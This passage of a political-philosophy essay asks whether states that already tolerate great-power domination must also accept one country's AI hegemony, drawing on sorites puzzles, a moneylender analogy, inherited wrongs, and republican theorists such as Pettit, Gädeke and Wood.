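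The same difference appears in Hammond's speech. He boasted that southern slaves did not vote, and warned that northern workers did and could overturn northern society by voting if they ever united. Because northern workers had that power, they were not essentially slaves.

A thought experiment can isolate the point by leaving out the racial hierarchy of American slavery. Suppose an employee works for a boss who can dismiss her at any time for any reason. A bonded servant owes his master $1,000 and may not leave until he has paid it. He earns $100 a month, and the master deducts $90 for food and lodging. The debt accrues 1 percent interest a month, so the remaining $10 covers only the interest and he can never leave. Both are subject to someone else's discretion, but the boss can only end the employee's current job, while the master can keep the servant from ever taking another. The employee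 can therefore consistently accept her own contract and refuse one like the servant's.

The employee's position depends on whether she could find another job. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, points out that an employer can dominate workers who are formally his equals simply by being their only source of income. If her firm is the only one in the valley, she is closer to the servant than her contract suggests. States differ in the same way. France in 1966 resembled an employee with savings and other offers, and South Korea in 1976 did not. For a state in South Korea's position, AI hegemony would differ less from the present order, but that hardly shows it should welcome AI hegemony, since it may have grounds to complain about both.

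### One small step at a time

Governments are more likely to face a long series of small decisions about AI than to vote on AI hegemony as a whole. They might decide whether to run the tax office on an American AI model, then the hospitals, then part of the army's planning. Each step may be sensible. This makes a version of the fourth premise more persuasive, because a government that took the previous step seems to have no reason to refuse the next, which is hardly any bigger.

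This is the sorites, or heap, problem. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a version about choices. As White (2017) describes it, a man wears a device that gives him a constant electric shock, controlled by a dial that goes up to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he keeps turning. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to switch the device off. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* discusses a version in which the wearer can never return to a lower setting.

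The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that neighbouring settings are really the same. If the wearer tried them all many times, she might call one setting moderately painful on 3.7 percent of occasions and the next on 4 percent. Each turn therefore adds some expected pain, and at some point the added pain outweighs the money. On this view, a careful government could find the exact step at which further dependence stops being worthwhile.

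Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the case of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Every choice is identical to the one before, so if the first cigarette was worth smoking, so is the ten-thousandth, and there is no tipping point. Dependence on a foreign power could work the same way. If each step has a 1 percent chance of making withdrawal impossible, the chance that a hundred steps will do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

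Their solution starts from the fact that many aims have no sharp boundary. Nobody can say which cigarette would ruin a smoker's health, but a smoker who wants to stay healthy still has to stop somewhere. Quinn thought the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. On both views, "you took the last step, so you must take this one" is the reasoning that leaves the wearer in agony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a general hazard that a series of decisions can serve a person's larger concerns very badly.

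Critics of AI hegemony may be suspected of drawing their line just above the level of domination they are used to. The heap problem gives them part of an answer, which is that a line can be somewhat arbitrary and still be worth drawing, like a speed limit. They can also explain roughly where the line should go, since a state needs enough exit options and counter-power to correct a mistake about how much dependence to accept. A government might therefore decide never to let an essential service rely on a foreign model unless it could run a substitute within, say, a month. The exact period is arbitrary, but such a rule would halt the series of steps toward greater dependence while the government was still able to halt it.

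### The last moneylender

Some series also have a step that is plainly bigger than the rest. Suppose a farmer in a village with four moneylenders needs 100 rupees for seed, and the harvest will be worth 150. Lending the money costs each lender about 10 rupees in time and risk. If the lenders compete, the farmer pays a little over 10 in interest. When one lender retires, and then another, little changes because the remaining two still undercut each other. When only one is left, he can charge nearly 50. He can also ask for things other than money, such as the farmer's silence at the village meeting.

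A farmer who tolerated four moneylenders could reasonably do a great deal to prevent the third departure, which would leave only one, even though each departure removes just one lender. The remaining lender might be generous and charge only 5, less than any lender charged under competition. The farmer would then be better off but would have to keep the lender happy.

A defender of hegemony can fairly object that the village example is too simple. Four lenders who fix their rates together are as bad as one, and great powers sometimes do cooperate against weaker states. Rival lenders might also burn the fields of each other's clients, as the superpowers fought in small countries during the Cold War. So the example shows only that accepting several powers doesn't commit anyone to accepting one, not that several are better all things considered. It also fits a decisive lead in AI better than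 a large one. With a large lead, the village would have one very rich lender and a few poor ones who could still make small loans.

### Inherited wrongs and new ones

People can have good reason to leave a bad arrangement in place even if they would never have created it. Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999, but it often lets owners leave asbestos in old buildings if it is in good condition, because removing it can release the fibres. That is no reason for British schools to accept asbestos in new classrooms.

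The same distinction helps a critic who tolerates the veto or the dollar's dominance but opposes AI hegemony. Removing either would hurt many people who did nothing to create it, whereas nobody yet relies on AI hegemony.

But the distinction can be an excuse. Bostrom and Ord mention omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to a smaller harm that results from acting. The distinction is also convenient for whoever already has the most power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states from its ban on nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and the same five hold vetoes on the Security Council. India has refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. The treaty's defenders can point out that the five promised in return to negotiate towards disarmament, but the five have not disarmed. Leaving an inherited wrong in place is much easier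 to justify if the people who benefit from it are working to reduce it.

Not everything in the present order counts as inherited, either. The Greenland agreement dates only from September 2026. The argument from inheritance would also stop working against AI hegemony if it arrived and the world adapted to it. AI hegemony would then be an inherited wrong itself, and critics who had relied on this distinction would have given its defenders a reason to leave it alone.

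### A rival's hegemony

The fourth premise does not specify who the hegemon is. If a Japanese voter who accepts American protection has no principled objection to American AI hegemony, Beijing could make a similar argument. Japan already lives with a neighbour that can hold back rare earths and veto any Security Council resolution, so by the same reasoning it would have no principled objection to Chinese AI hegemony, which would be more of the domination it already lives with.

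Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei would not accept this conclusion. They can resist it because the premise rules out only the objection to domination as such. They can still say that China would treat people worse, and there are serious reasons to fear that it would. We can test whether this is their whole objection by asking whether Americans would be content to live at the mercy of a Chinese hegemon that everyone expected to leave American elections, newspapers and churches alone. Those who would not be content are objecting to domination itself, and they can hardly tell the Japanese that the same objection is confused when the hegemon is American.

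An American who would be content is at least consistent. But the case then depends entirely on the hegemon's character, and comparisons with NATO and the dollar add little to it.

### The benevolent despot

The best argument from character is that a good hegemon would protect weak states from everyone else. If ten states can each coerce the other nine, there are 10 × 9 = 90 relations in which one state has power over another. A hegemon that disarmed the other nine would leave only 9, its own power over each of them. Anyone who wants as little domination as possible might therefore seem committed to welcoming the hegemon.

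Pettit rejects this reasoning for the case of a benevolent despot, whom he calls the "most unconstrained source of domination". The despot prevents others from dominating by becoming too strong for any of them to resist, which also removes every check on the despot's own power. Counting relations leaves out this loss of checks. In the world of ten states, a government that bullies another still has to worry about the other eight, while the hegemon has no state to worry about.

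Pettit allows that controlling an oppressive state might bring its people compensating gains, and the political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni think that outsiders may, in exceptional cases, infringe a state's freedom from domination to reduce domination overall. Gädeke replies that this treats domination as if it were an intervention. An intervention has a purpose and an endpoint, so people can weigh it against what it achieves. Domination is a continuing relation in which the weaker side is not treated as worth hearing, and the stronger side cannot begin it for one good purpose and then end it. Its effects are also much harder to predict. An AI hegemon that used its power to stop a war in one decade would still have that power in the next, when its government might want to use it for something else.

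Gädeke, then, holds that gains elsewhere never make arbitrary power legitimate. This is a very strong argument against an open-ended hegemony, but it seems too strict as a ban on all compensation. Estonia borders Russia, so it has good reason to want American soldiers even if their presence gives Washington power over it. Gains can more plausibly compensate for a relation that the weaker state can leave, because it can leave when the gains stop.

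### The objection turned on the present order

If domination is a good reason to oppose AI hegemony, it is also a reason to object to parts of the world as it is. After the American Civil War, labour reformers reasoned similarly about the comparison Hammond had drawn between slavery and wage labour. They agreed that wage workers depended on their employers' will, so to be consistent they condemned wage labour too, and concluded that workers should own their workplaces together.

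Gädeke, who holds that no state may be dominated at all, would welcome the same conclusion about states, as would Getachew and other critics who already reject the present order. Wood goes furthest. He argues that a stronger state dominates a weaker one unless something forces it to respect the weaker one's interests. In his view, making states equally powerful would mean breaking up large countries against their people's wishes, and even perfect fortifications would not stop an embargo or a cyberattack. A voluntary league would help, but its members could leave and could not compel one another, so a well-behaved league would resemble a lenient master. He concludes that republicans must work towards a global state, which would enforce equal rights, keep every country out of extreme poverty and let each contest its decisions.

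Pettit concedes that a world state, or a world without states, might satisfy the republican ideal better, but he sets both aside and works with the states that exist. He can also resist Wood's argument, because his test counts social norms and the reactions of third parties as protection if they are reliable enough, so a league might be enough. A league also seems safer, since a global state with enough force to restrain the United States would itself be very hard to restrain. An AI hegemon would not qualify as Wood's global state unless other countries could overrule it.

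Defenders of the present order can answer the objection without endorsing world government. It applies to what Washington could do to Taiwan in 1988, or can do now to a small country's banks, but hardly to America's alliance with France. Where it does apply, they can say that the benefits outweigh the wrong, or that reform would be better than abolition. Enforceable guarantees of access to AI models, for example, would reduce American power over allies without ending any alliance. Those who dislike republican theory can oppose AI hegemony as too great a risk instead of as domination. Bostrom and Ord observe that uncertain changes may also turn out better than expected, but a state that waits can usually still accept hegemony later, while accepting it now may be irreversible.

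Defenders cannot use the complaint about domination against AI hegemony and ignore it everywhere else. Britain, for example, fears losing access to American AI, but it also holds one of the five vetoes on the UN Security Council. If a British government told Washington that no state should live at another's mercy, it would have to listen when Argentina or Kenya said much the same to Britain.
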